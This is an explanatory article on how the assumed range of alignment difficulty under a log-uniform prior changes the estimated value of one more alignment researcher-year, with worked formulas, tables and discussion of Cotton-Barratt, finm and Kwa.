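# How the assumed range of alignment difficulty changes the estimated value of one more alignment researcher

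## Why would alignment research have logarithmic returns?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Alignment research is the technical work on that problem.

Nobody knows how much work alignment needs, even to the nearest factor of ten. It might take a few hundred person-years or more than a million. A common model therefore assigns equal probability to each order of magnitude (factor of ten) that seems possible. Under this assumption, each doubling of total research effort raises the chance of success by the same amount, which is what "logarithmic returns" means here. The size of that increase depends on the range of difficulty assumed, and there is no agreed range. A simple formula combines the range with the expected size of the research effort to estimate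 how much one more researcher adds to the chance of success.

### A problem with a threshold

The model comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which is about choosing between research problems when nobody knows how hard they are. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving a laptop to every child, which is also hard, but a competent planner could estimate its cost fairly well.

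How well someone can estimate the difficulty of a task depends on whether there are similar tasks to compare it with. Someone who has proofread many pages can estimate the time for a 100,000-word book quite closely, because the job repeats a familiar task. A research question needs to be answered only once, and often resembles nothing anyone has finished before. Dividing the question into parts does not help much either. As Cotton-Barratt points out, a single part may account for nearly all the difficulty, so quick progress on the others is weak evidence of how much work remains.

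To make the problem tractable, he supposes that it remains unsolved below a threshold of D units of effort and is completely solved at D. For alignment, the natural unit is a researcher-year of average quality, so D is the total number of researcher-years at which alignment would succeed. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) calls problems of this kind "all-or-nothing" and gives open questions in AI alignment as a possible example. It compares them to Fermat's last theorem, where ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth far less than the whole proof, and where Fermat could not have known whether the remaining work would take six months or three centuries.

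Suppose a solution takes D researcher-years, and the field will have spent R researcher-years by the time the world needs one. An extra researcher-year changes the outcome only if D lies between R and R + 1, because the field would succeed without it if D were smaller and fail even with it if D were larger. The value of the extra year is therefore the probability that D falls in that range, multiplied by the value of a solution. Estimating that probability requires some view of which values of D are likely.

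### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

A prior describes how likely each possible value seems before the work begins. Someone who knows only that D lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years would express a strong opinion by choosing the obvious prior, which gives every whole number in that range the same probability. Nine tenths of those numbers are larger than 100,000, so they would be 90% sure that alignment needs more than 100,000 researcher-years and 99% sure that it needs more than 10,000.

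On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. A log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly along this scale, giving each factor of ten the same share.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that ignorance of scale requires this choice. He defines complete ignorance of scale as a state of knowledge that stays the same when the units change. He imagines two observers whose watches run at different rates, both wholly ignorant of the time scale of some process. Since they know the same things, they should assign the same prior. Similarly, one alignment analyst might count effort in researcher-years and another in researcher-months. If both use the same density f for the required effort D, then f must satisfy f(D) = a·f(aD) for every conversion factor a, and the only solutions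 have the form c/D for some constant c. The probability that D lies between any value A and ten times A is then always c·ln 10. Jaynes credits the form of this prior to the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

However, a density of c/D over all positive numbers has an infinite total, so it cannot be a probability distribution. It needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and choosing them requires some knowledge about scale, which contradicts the argument's premise that the scale is unknown.

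Philosophers object more generally that a prior from ignorance depends on the choice of variable. John Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives the example of light of an unknown colour. Nothing in the situation favours spreading belief evenly over wavelength rather than frequency, but the two choices give different probabilities. If belief is even over wavelength, the bands 400–500 and 600–700 nanometres are equally likely. Those bands are 150 and 70 terahertz wide when measured by frequency, so if belief is even over frequency, the first is more than twice as likely as the second.

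The log-uniform prior avoids the problem in this example. The logarithm of frequency is a constant minus the logarithm of wavelength, so an even spread over one is an even spread over the other, and the same is true for squares and other powers. But if D consists of 1,000 researcher-years of routine work plus an unknown remainder, a prior that is log-uniform over the remainder is not log-uniform over D. Norton thinks complete ignorance should not be represented by probabilities at all, in which case there would be no marginal value to compute. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to know nothing, but a weaker one to someone who has a rough opinion about the range and must choose a career or a grant anyway. Cotton-Barratt observes that such choices already involve an implicit judgement about difficulty.

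His own defence of the log-uniform prior is more modest than the argument from invariance. Beliefs about a hard problem draw on too many pieces of evidence for anyone to write down the true distribution, so he asks only what general shape it should have. He counts us as not knowing D's order of magnitude if, for every value X, the probability that D lies between X and 10X is at most 30%. The 30% threshold can be changed, and a lower one requires greater uncertainty. He also considers complete ignorance, which leads him to a Pareto distribution instead.

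A belief that passes the test cannot be concentrated in a narrow range on the logarithmic scale. It will also tend to be smooth, with a single peak unless the person has several distinct ideas of how the solution might come about. Because a wide, smooth curve is nowhere very far from flat, he replaces it with a box that is level between L and U and zero outside. In his example, the box stays within roughly a factor of two of the curve over the central range, a fit he calls neither fantastic nor terrible. finm says that the true distribution is almost certainly not log-uniform, and that the box serves as a local approximation around the amount of work the world will do anyway. This claim is weaker than Jaynes's and easier to defend, but it supports the formula only near the middle of a broad curve.

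### From the range to the value of one researcher-year

Let w, the width of the range, be its length on the natural-logarithm scale:

w = ln U − ln L = ln(U/L)

The probabilities must add up to one, so a level box of length w has height 1/w. The chance that the field solves alignment with R researcher-years is the part of the box that lies to the left of R. Its length is ln R − ln L, and multiplying by the height gives

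P(solved by R) = ln(R/L) / w

for any R between L and U. Cotton-Barratt gives the same expression with different letters.

The marginal value, meaning the rise in this probability from one more researcher-year, is the slope of the expression at R. The slope of ln R is 1/R, and w does not change with R, so

Marginal value = 1 / (R·w)

Both factors have a plain interpretation. One researcher-year increases the total effort by the fraction 1/R, which moves the field that distance along the logarithmic scale. Each unit of distance on that scale is worth 1/w in probability. For a doubling, the distance moved is ln(2R/L) − ln(R/L) = ln 2, and therefore

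Value of a doubling = ln 2 / w

provided that the doubled effort is still below U. R has dropped out of the expression, which is why every doubling inside the range has the same value.

The baseline values are L = 100, U = 1,000,000 and R = 10,000 researcher-years. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the values are illustrative and useful mainly because they keep the arithmetic simple. 100 researcher-years is the work of twenty people for five years, 10,000 is the work of a thousand people for ten years, and 1,000,000 is the work of 50,000 people for twenty years.

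The ratio U/L is 10,000, so w = ln(10,000) = 9.21. The range covers four factors of ten with 25% of the probability in each, so it passes the 30% test (a level box shorter than about 3.3 factors of ten would fail). The chance of success is ln(100)/9.21, or 50%. A doubling adds 0.693/9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points. One more researcher-year adds 1/(10,000 × 9.21), or about 1.09 in 100,000, and a person who stays for ten years adds a little over 1 in 10,000.

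With the range held fixed, a change in the size of the field has these effects:

| Total effort R (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Gain from doubling R | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 7.5 points | 10.9 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 7.5 points | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 7.5 points | 0.109 in 100,000 |

If every doubling of the field adds the same amount, each extra researcher-year must add less than the one before. Doubling the field from 1,000 researcher-years takes another 1,000, while doubling it from 100,000 takes another 100,000 to add the same 7.5 points. Returns also diminish within a single doubling. At 10,000 researcher-years, one more year adds 1.09 in 100,000. If each of the next 10,000 years added that much, together they would add 10.9 points. They add 7.5 because the value of an extra year falls by half by the time the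 field reaches 20,000.

The baseline also shows why a single best guess of D is a poor substitute for the whole distribution. Under this prior, the average value of D is about 109,000 researcher-years because a few very large possible values raise it. A planner who treated that average as the true difficulty would conclude that a field of 10,000 researcher-years was certain to fail and that another researcher was worth nothing, even though the field has an even chance of success under the same prior. A single best guess can also make one researcher seem too important. finm is mainly concerned with people whose best guess for D is just above the amount of work the world will do without them, and who infer that their own work will decide the outcome. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that one researcher will very probably make no difference to the outcome, but that the small chance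 of making one can still justify the work.

Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), connects the formula to the informal checklist that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to compare causes. The worth of a solution corresponds to the scale of the problem, 1/R to its neglectedness, and the remaining factor, here 1/w, to its tractability.

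That essay mostly treats problems where extra research makes a solution arrive sooner. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times the total so far, which gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. Fusion would be valuable whenever it arrived, but in the alignment version of the model a solution counts only if it comes in time, and R is the effort completed by then. In a comment on finm's post, Cotton-Barratt noted that the speed-up calculation goes wrong mainly when the solution is needed by a particular time.

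### Returns in expectation and returns after the fact

The smooth curve that rises by 7.5 points per doubling describes a state of belief, not something anyone could observe. If D is 40,000, a graph of actual success against effort would stay at zero until 40,000 researcher-years, showing no returns, and then jump to one. Returns are logarithmic in expectation entirely because we don't know where the jump is.

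Cotton-Barratt also proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields of research that contain many different problems. Under this law, a field's total benefit observably grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it, over a reasonable range. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion in 1978 from the history of science. He noted that first-rate discoveries arrived at a roughly steady pace while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern expected from logarithmic returns. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt grants that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

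Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems in each factor of ten and no link between a problem's difficulty and its benefit. Solving the problems in one factor of ten then takes about ten times the resources needed for the factor of ten below, and yields about the same benefit. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of resources adds a similar benefit. This explanation doesn't depend on uncertainty about how difficult the problems are.

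Cotton-Barratt checked how much the logarithmic pattern depends on researchers knowing which problems are easy. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last, researchers worked on all of them in parallel. The marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the return after 200, where a strict logarithm implies a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units the return fell by a factor of 1.4, where the logarithm implies 2. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The approximation is decent in the middle of a field's life and poorer near the end. It may also be poor near the beginning, since Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones, with the number of first-rate contributors as a rough proxy for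 progress.

This evidence does not support the threshold model of alignment, even though the curves look alike, so the formula for alignment rests on the prior alone. The law for whole fields holds only if no single discovery is much more valuable than the rest. For problems where one discovery dominates, Cotton-Barratt refers readers to the single-problem model or a hybrid of the two. If alignment has one threshold, the field could produce useful results at a steady rate for decades while D lay anywhere above the effort spent so far. If alignment consists of many problems that each reduce the danger a little, its returns could be logarithmic after the fact, but they would measure partial progress, and 1/(R·w) would no longer be the chance that an extra year tips the outcome.

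### Simplifications

The baseline figures depend on several assumptions that are not literally true:

- Difficulty is a fixed number, so luck plays no part in how much work a solution takes; Cotton-Barratt thought that allowing for luck would change the expectations little, but the essay contains no calculation to show it.
- Success is all or nothing, so a partial solution is worth nothing and further work after D adds nothing, which Cotton-Barratt conceded is not always a good model when a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay questioned it.
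- Researchers are equal and interchangeable, so a year from the best person in the field counts the same as a year from the newest.
- R is known in advance, and a newcomer raises it by exactly one researcher-year for each year worked, without drawing other people into the field or displacing them from it.

The formulas also take for granted that some finite amount of work would solve alignment, and that the required amount is not zero.

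## How much does a wider range lower the value of one more researcher?

The marginal value depends on 1/(R·w), so doubling the width w halves it, as long as R stays the same and lies inside the range. This is because a wider range puts less probability on each stretch of the logarithmic scale. This inverse-width rule is the main point of the 2024 post by Fin Moorhouse (finm).

In the following table R is always 10,000 researcher-years and lies at the midpoint of each range on the logarithmic scale:

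| Range of difficulty (researcher-years) | Width (orders of magnitude) | Probability in each factor of ten | Chance of success | Gain from doubling R | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 15 points | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 7.5 points | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 100,000,000 | 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 3.8 points | 0.54 in 100,000 |

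The middle row is the baseline. In the last row, the upper bound is the work of five million people for twenty years, and the lower bound would mean that one person could have solved alignment in a year. Few people would defend that lower bound today, but the row shows how slowly the value falls as the range grows.

Two people can agree that alignment has a 50% chance of success, as it does in every row, and still disagree by a factor of four about the value of another researcher. The odds depend on how far along the range R lies, while the marginal value depends on R and the length of the range. Asking people for the odds of success therefore won't show how much they should value extra work.

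Cotton-Barratt's 30% test limits how far narrowing the range can raise the value. The two-order range fails the test, and the narrowest range that passes gives 1.30 in 100,000, only a fifth more than the baseline. Every wider range passes, so the test doesn't limit how far widening can lower the value.

Someone undecided between two ranges should average the marginal values, not the widths. Equal confidence in the two-order and eight-order ranges gives 1.36 in 100,000, while a single range of five orders, the average width, gives 0.87 in 100,000. The narrow range has more influence on the average because it puts more probability close to R.

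### What goes wrong with a single best guess

A single best guess of how much work alignment needs is a range with zero width. With such a guess, extra work appears to be worth either the full value of solving alignment or nothing, depending on whether it raises the total work done past the guess.

finm worries about people who think the world is just short of a solution, and that almost all of the world's value therefore depends on their joining a final push. He grants that hardly anyone makes this mistake so openly, since most accept that others might solve the problem without them or that the push might fail.

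Suppose a community plans to add 1,000 researcher-years to a field that will otherwise reach 10,000, and its best guess for D is 10,500. If that guess were exactly right, the community would be certain to decide the outcome. But suppose D is only known to be within a factor of three of the guess, which is about how well finm thinks people can estimate the cost of a railway or a cruise ship. With a log-uniform prior over that range, the chance of deciding the outcome falls to 4.3%. It is 1.0% under the baseline range and 0.5% under the eight-order range.

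Most of the fall comes from assuming any real uncertainty at all. Moving from certainty about the difficulty to a range of a factor of three either way divides the community's chance by 23. Widening the range to the baseline of four orders of magnitude divides it by a further factor of a little over four. The argument for joining the push therefore fails even for someone who thinks alignment is about as predictable as a large construction project.

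Ten years of work has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of changing the outcome under the baseline range and about a 1 in 18,000 chance under the eight-order range. These figures make it easier to judge the "moderate fatalism" that finm recommends. Whether the work is still worthwhile depends on the stakes. If failure would kill a billion people, that work would save about 109,000 lives in expectation under the baseline range and about 54,000 under the wider one. Doubling the width of the range would change a career decision only if the next best option were worth more than half as much as this work is under the baseline.

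### When a wider range raises the value

The inverse-width rule applies only while R is inside the range. Cotton-Barratt commented on finm's post that best guesses can also make extra work look less valuable than it is. Someone whose best guess is that the field will fail even with their help will see no point in helping. If they allow for the possibility that the problem is easier than they think, the situation looks less bleak, because in some of those cases their work would turn failure into success. finm agreed and said he should have mentioned this.

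More uncertainty can help or hurt, as an example from the post shows. Someone has a fixed budget and wants to complete one personal project. Project A has a known cost just within the budget, and Project B has the same expected cost but much more uncertainty. finm recommends Project A, because Project B might go over budget. If Project A's known cost were just above the budget, the better choice would be Project B, because only it would have any chance of being finished.

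For alignment, suppose a pessimist thinks D is around a million researcher-years, while R is still 10,000. The next table widens the pessimist's range without moving its midpoint:

| Range of difficulty (researcher-years) | Width (orders of magnitude) | Chance of success | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 to 10^7 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 10^4 to 10^8 | 4 | 0% | 1.09 in 100,000 |
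| 10^3 to 10^9 | 6 | 17% | 0.72 in 100,000 |
| 10^2 to 10^10 | 8 | 25% | 0.54 in 100,000 |

With the narrowest range, the field has no chance, so another researcher adds no value. Widening the range from two orders of magnitude to six raises the value from zero to 0.72 in 100,000. Once the range includes R, further widening lowers the value in the usual way. The jump in the second row, where R lies exactly on the lower bound, comes from the sharp edges of the log-uniform prior and is not a reason to prefer that range.

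An optimist who is sure that D lies between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years thinks a field of 10,000 cannot fail, so they also see no value in another researcher until they widen their range.

More uncertainty therefore lowers the value of extra work for anyone whose range already includes R, while some extra uncertainty raises it for anyone who is confident of success or failure. Such confidence needs a defence, because a range that starts at 10^5 gives no probability to anything below it. *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?* (2017) makes a similar point about priors for physical quantities. It notes that a bounded uniform prior is never uninformative, since its hard bounds exclude some values, and recommends further justification when a narrow range affects the result.

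### Width compared with the size of the field

Widening the assumed range from two orders of magnitude to eight divides the marginal value by four, even though the ratio of the largest possible difficulty to the smallest grows by a factor of a million. Making R ten times larger within an unchanged range divides the marginal value by ten. Getting the same reduction from width alone would require widening the baseline range from four orders of magnitude to forty.

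R has the larger effect because it enters the formula directly, while the bounds enter only through a logarithm. Setting the ratio U/L ten times too high, so that the assumed range spans five orders of magnitude instead of four, makes the estimate 20% too low. Setting R ten times too high makes it 90% too low. An analyst with limited time to improve the estimate should therefore spend most of that time on the expected size of the field.

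A funder deciding whether to double the whole field has a different problem, because R cancels out of the value of a doubling and only the width matters. The difference between 15 points and 3.8 points could easily determine whether the money is well spent.

Nobody knows R either, and finm lists this among the things his simple model leaves out. Uncertainty about R raises the estimated value of one more researcher, the opposite of the effect of uncertainty about D. Suppose the field is equally likely to reach 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, and the baseline range for D applies in both cases. One more researcher-year is worth 10.9 in 100,000 if the field stays small and 0.109 in 100,000 if it grows large. The average is about 5.5 in 100,000, five times the value at R = 10,000, which is the midpoint of the two possibilities on a logarithmic scale. Almost all of the average comes from the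 case where the field stays small.

### The same rule when luck plays a part

In the threshold model, D and R alone determine the outcome. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a later article from the research organisation Forethought, uses a model in which the outcome also depends on luck. Moorhouse wrote the article from a note by Cotton-Barratt, and Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested the formal model. The article is about the chance that a civilisation reaches a mostly great future if it survives, but the model applies more widely.

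It begins with a campaign to get a bill through a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and will probably use their own judgement. In the other, the mayor already has a firm position that most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what it is. The bill has even odds in both versions, yet lobbying seems more useful when the members are undecided.

The model gives the outcome an objective probability p, which nobody knows exactly. A unit of effort moves the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount α. The resulting rise in p is α·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Averaging over the uncertainty about p gives

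Expected gain = α·[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p and Var(p) is their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. If the average stays the same, more spread means less expected gain. The gain falls to zero for someone who is sure that p is either 0 or 1 but does not know which.

If belief is spread evenly over a range of log-odds, this formula gives the inverse-width rule again. With a range from 1:100 to 100:1, the expected gain is 0.106α, compared with 0.25α for someone who is certain that p is 50%. With a range from 1:10,000 to 10,000:1, which is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.054α, about half as much. The rule therefore holds even if alignment has no perfectly sharp threshold, but it assumes that α is unrelated to p. Forethought warns that α differs enormously between problems.

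With Moorhouse's best-guess distribution for a flourishing future, uncertainty lowers the expected gain by about 60% compared with knowing p exactly. He was struck by how small such reductions were, even for distributions where the outcome looked almost completely predetermined, and wrote that when people are this uncertain, a twofold change "feels like small change". Similarly, in the first table in this section, adding six orders of magnitude to the range reduces the value only fourfold.

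### How much can tractability vary?

In the 80,000 Hours checklist, tractability means the fraction of a problem that doubling its resources would solve in expectation. For alignment, this is the value of a doubling. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that this fraction varies much less between problems than people tend to assume. The 80,000 Hours scale for tractability covers four orders of magnitude, compared with eight for the scale of a problem and six for neglectedness, but Kwa thinks two or three orders of magnitude would be enough for most problems that people take the time to analyse.

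Kwa takes a 10% chance of a solution per doubling of resources as his reference point. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to gain a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. For example, he thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the reference point, and important problems are rarely that easy. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the reference point in either direction, a hundredfold range overall.

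Kwa's lower limit, a 1% gain per doubling, implies a range a hundred doublings long, or about thirty orders of magnitude. His upper limit, 100%, implies a single doubling, so U is twice L. A 10% gain implies ten doublings, or about three orders of magnitude. The ranges of two, four and eight orders in the first table are well inside these limits. If Kwa is right, someone who doubts every particular choice of range can still expect a doubling to be worth between 1 and 100 percentage points.

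Kwa requires that returns be roughly logarithmic, that the problem be solvable in theory, and that there be some plan of attack. Clearing a pile of rubbish fails the first condition, because the work grows in proportion to the amount removed. Physicists do not work on teleportation because the laws of physics may forbid it and nobody knows where to begin. A commenter noted that this might apply to AI, citing Rob Bensinger's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that is correct, alignment may be one of Kwa's exceptions.

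Another commenter described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", to be dropped once something is known about how a problem works. When COVID appeared, for example, nobody had yet spent money on finding and distributing a vaccine, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could never pay for distribution to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success. In the threshold model, L was clearly far above $2 million.

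One reader objected that Kwa had assumed his conclusion by supposing that each doubling of resources solves a similar fraction of the problem. Kwa replied that his assumption concerns a single problem as it receives more resources, while his conclusion compares different problems. This is correct, but the assumption only makes each doubling worth the same as the last and doesn't determine how much each is worth. The hundredfold limit comes from his judgement that a thousand times the resources would usually give more than a 10% chance of success, which is already a judgement about how wide the range of difficulty can be. People who share that judgement can use the limit to check their estimates, but Kwa's argument gives others no independent reason to accept it.

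Commenters disagreed about this judgement when they discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. Another thought an estimate below 1% was reasonable if the student had already tried every available tool and could not learn new ones. The first commenter later said they kept changing their mind, and that the answer partly depended on whether the student could learn new material.

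Multiplying a correct figure for tractability by the average value of success can give a misleading result. finm imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has a less than 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. An hour's work is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes with the puzzle that is almost impossible to solve. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about half, gives $250 instead.

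Something similar could happen with alignment. An extra researcher-year changes the outcome only if D is very close to R, so its value depends on how much a solution is worth in that case. If failure would be much worse when alignment is extremely hard than when it is moderately hard, an average over all difficulties would exaggerate the value of the extra year, and changing the width of the range would not be enough to correct this.

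### Why complete ignorance is not neutral

As the width of the range grows without bound, 1/(R·w) approaches zero whatever the value of R, and so does the value of doubling the field or making it a thousand times larger. A very wide range therefore implies that adding researchers has almost no value, even though it may seem like a cautious choice for someone with no idea how hard alignment is.

If the range spans 1,000 orders of magnitude and is centred on R = 10,000, only 2% of the probability lies within ten orders of magnitude of R on either side. The prior gives a 49% chance that alignment takes less than a millionth of a researcher-year, which is a few seconds of work, and a 49% chance that it takes more than 10^14 researcher-years, which is more than everyone now alive could supply in 12,000 years. Making the field a thousand times larger would raise the chance of success by 0.3 percentage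 points. Anyone who adopts this prior to avoid taking a position is therefore taking a very strong one, because it implies near certainty that human effort is irrelevant.

As the range widens without limit, the value of one more researcher always approaches zero, but the chance of success depends on how the bounds move. It stays at 50% if both bounds move away from R at the same rate on the logarithmic scale. If the upper bound moves away three times as fast as the lower bound, the chance approaches 25%, and other rates can produce any figure between 0% and 100%. It approaches 100% if only the lower bound moves and 0% if only the upper bound moves.

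The density c/D is a probability distribution only if the range has both a lower and an upper bound. It gives every factor of ten the same share of the probability, and without both bounds there are infinitely many factors of ten. Any positive share, however small, then makes the total infinite, and a share of zero makes the total zero.

Statisticians call a prior with an infinite total "improper", and they sometimes use one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that an improper prior can lead to a proper distribution once enough data arrive, but doesn't always. In its example, a single trial has two possible results and an unknown chance of success. A prior that is level over all log-odds leaves the distribution improper whichever result occurs, while a prior that is level over probabilities from 0 to 1 gives a proper distribution. *Asteroseismology* (2014), a text on studying stars through their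 oscillations, warns that improper priors are unsuitable for comparing models. For alignment, learning that the problem is still unsolved after a certain amount of work would rule out lower difficulties but leave infinitely many factors of ten above them, so the total would remain infinite.

Climate scientists have had the same problem with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* argues that no prior can represent true ignorance about this quantity. Some researchers had used a uniform prior from 0°C to 20°C and called it ignorant, although it gives a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6°C. The calculation gave no proper distribution without an upper bound, and the results depended strongly on which bound the researchers chose.

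A wide prior does little harm when good measurements are available. In one of the astronomical models, the prior on a star-like object's brightness runs from about that of the Sun to that of the faintest object the Hubble Space Telescope can identify. *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?* considers this range wide enough not to affect the result. Observations of the object determine the answer, so widening the range further would make almost no difference. We have no such measurements of alignment difficulty, so each extra order of magnitude in the range lowers the estimate further. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to choose a width and defend it, even someone who would prefer to claim complete ignorance.

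## What happens near the ends of the range, and with smoother tails?

Anyone who chooses a width for the log-uniform prior also decides exactly where the range begins and ends. At each bound, the marginal value falls from its full 1/(R·w) to nothing. The next table keeps R at 10,000 researcher-years and the upper bound at 1,000,000, and raises the lower bound:

| Lower bound L (researcher-years) | Width (orders of magnitude) | Chance of success | Gain from one more researcher-year |
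|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 50% | 1.09 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 33% | 1.45 in 100,000 |
| 9,999 | 2 | almost 0% | 2.17 in 100,000 |
| 10,001 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the lower bound rules out the easy versions of alignment and shortens the range, so the value of another researcher-year rises until the bound passes R, then drops to zero. That drop comes from moving the bound by two researcher-years, and nobody could know the bound that precisely. Lowering the upper bound has a similar effect. If L stays at 100, lowering U from 1,000,000 to just above 10,000 doubles the value, but lowering it slightly further makes success certain, so another researcher adds nothing.

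The value of added effort changes less abruptly at the ends of the range when the addition is large, because part of the addition can fall inside the range. With the baseline range, a doubling that stays inside the range adds 7.5 percentage points. Doubling a field of 60 researcher-years adds 2.0 points, since only the effort between 100 and 120 counts, and doubling a field of 600,000 researcher-years adds 5.5.

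The figures for alignment are so rough that an analyst could easily end up on the wrong side of a bound. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a scale of difficulty with marks for a trivial problem, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the unsolved P versus NP question in mathematics, and an impossible problem. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on these marks. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million, and that alignment has so far received between 3,600 and 27,000. Most of these figures are rough estimates from language models, and in one comparison a model's range for alignment ended at about 12,000, where another model's began.

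The author thinks alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, but can't rule out that it needs a new way of thinking. Using the two projects as hard bounds would make the case for going into alignment research depend on how much work went into steam-engine safety. In a field that will reach 27,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year is worth 0.68 in 100,000 if steam-engine safety took 15,000 person-years. If it took 30,000, one more is worth nothing, because the field's total would still be below the lower bound.

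### When a sharp end is justified

A sharp end to the range makes sense when someone knows a definite fact about the work. Cotton-Barratt gives an example for each end.

In the first, a task consists of a problem of radically unknown difficulty and a repetitive, predictable part that takes 1,000 researcher-years. The possible totals may bunch together just above 1,000. Suppose the unknown part could take anything from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a log-uniform prior. Doubling the field's total work from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then adds 40 percentage points to the chance of finishing the task. The next doubling adds 9.5 points and the one after that 7.4, and later doublings settle towards 6.0. The minimum therefore greatly raises the value of another researcher-year just after the field passes it, but by only 11% once the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work.

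In the second example, a slow, repetitive method would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, and nobody knows whether there is a quicker one. Belief is then spread over difficulties up to about 100,000, with a spike at the end. If the baseline prior described the search for a quicker method, the 25% of probability above 100,000 would all move into the spike. If people knew how much work the slow method takes to within 10%, the spike would add about 1.25 in 100,000 to the chance of success from each researcher-year between 90,000 and 110,000. That is more than ten times the baseline value for a field of that size. Above 110,000, success would be certain and further work would add nothing.

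A minimum for the amount of work alignment requires is easier to defend than a maximum. Any solution would probably need some routine testing before people could rely on it, so the minimum is above zero. Setting a maximum would require a method that is known to work if enough people carry it out, and nobody has shown that such a method exists.

The COVID vaccine, which a commenter on Kwa's post gave as an exception to logarithmic returns, also had a known minimum cost. The commenter added that early work can still be valuable by attracting later spending, which might restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. But with COVID, it was obvious that far more than $2 million would be spent later, regardless of what the early work achieved.

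In the threshold model, an early vaccine dollar counts as much as a later one if the world eventually spends enough. Similarly, early alignment work can be valuable even if the field has so far done much less than the minimum. Another researcher-year is worthless only if the field will still be below the minimum when the world needs a solution.

### Four priors with the same middle half

Without a definite fact about the work, a prior that tapers off is easier to defend than one that stops. There are many ways to taper, and the following comparison shows how much the choice matters. Four curves describe belief about the logarithm of D, measured in orders of magnitude:

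- The uniform curve is the box used so far, with no tails at all.
- The normal curve is the familiar bell, whose tails become thin very quickly.
- The logistic curve looks similar near the centre, but far out its height falls by a constant factor for each order of magnitude.
- The Cauchy curve has much heavier tails, because far out its height falls only with the square of the distance.

All four distributions have a median of 10,000 researcher-years and quartiles of 1,000 and 100,000. They also all pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test. The highest probability within any single factor of ten is 25% for the uniform, 26% for the normal, 27% for the logistic and just under 30% for the Cauchy.

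The table gives the height of each curve, in probability per order of magnitude:

| Distance from the median (orders of magnitude) | Uniform | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25, then 0 just beyond | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The value of one more researcher-year is the curve's height at R divided by R·ln 10. When R and the median are both 10,000, the values for the four distributions range from 1.09 in 100,000 for the uniform to 1.38 in 100,000 for the Cauchy. If the whole curve shifts to a higher median of 1,000,000, which is 100 times R, the values per 100,000 are 0.47 for the normal, 0.43 for the logistic and 0.28 for the Cauchy.

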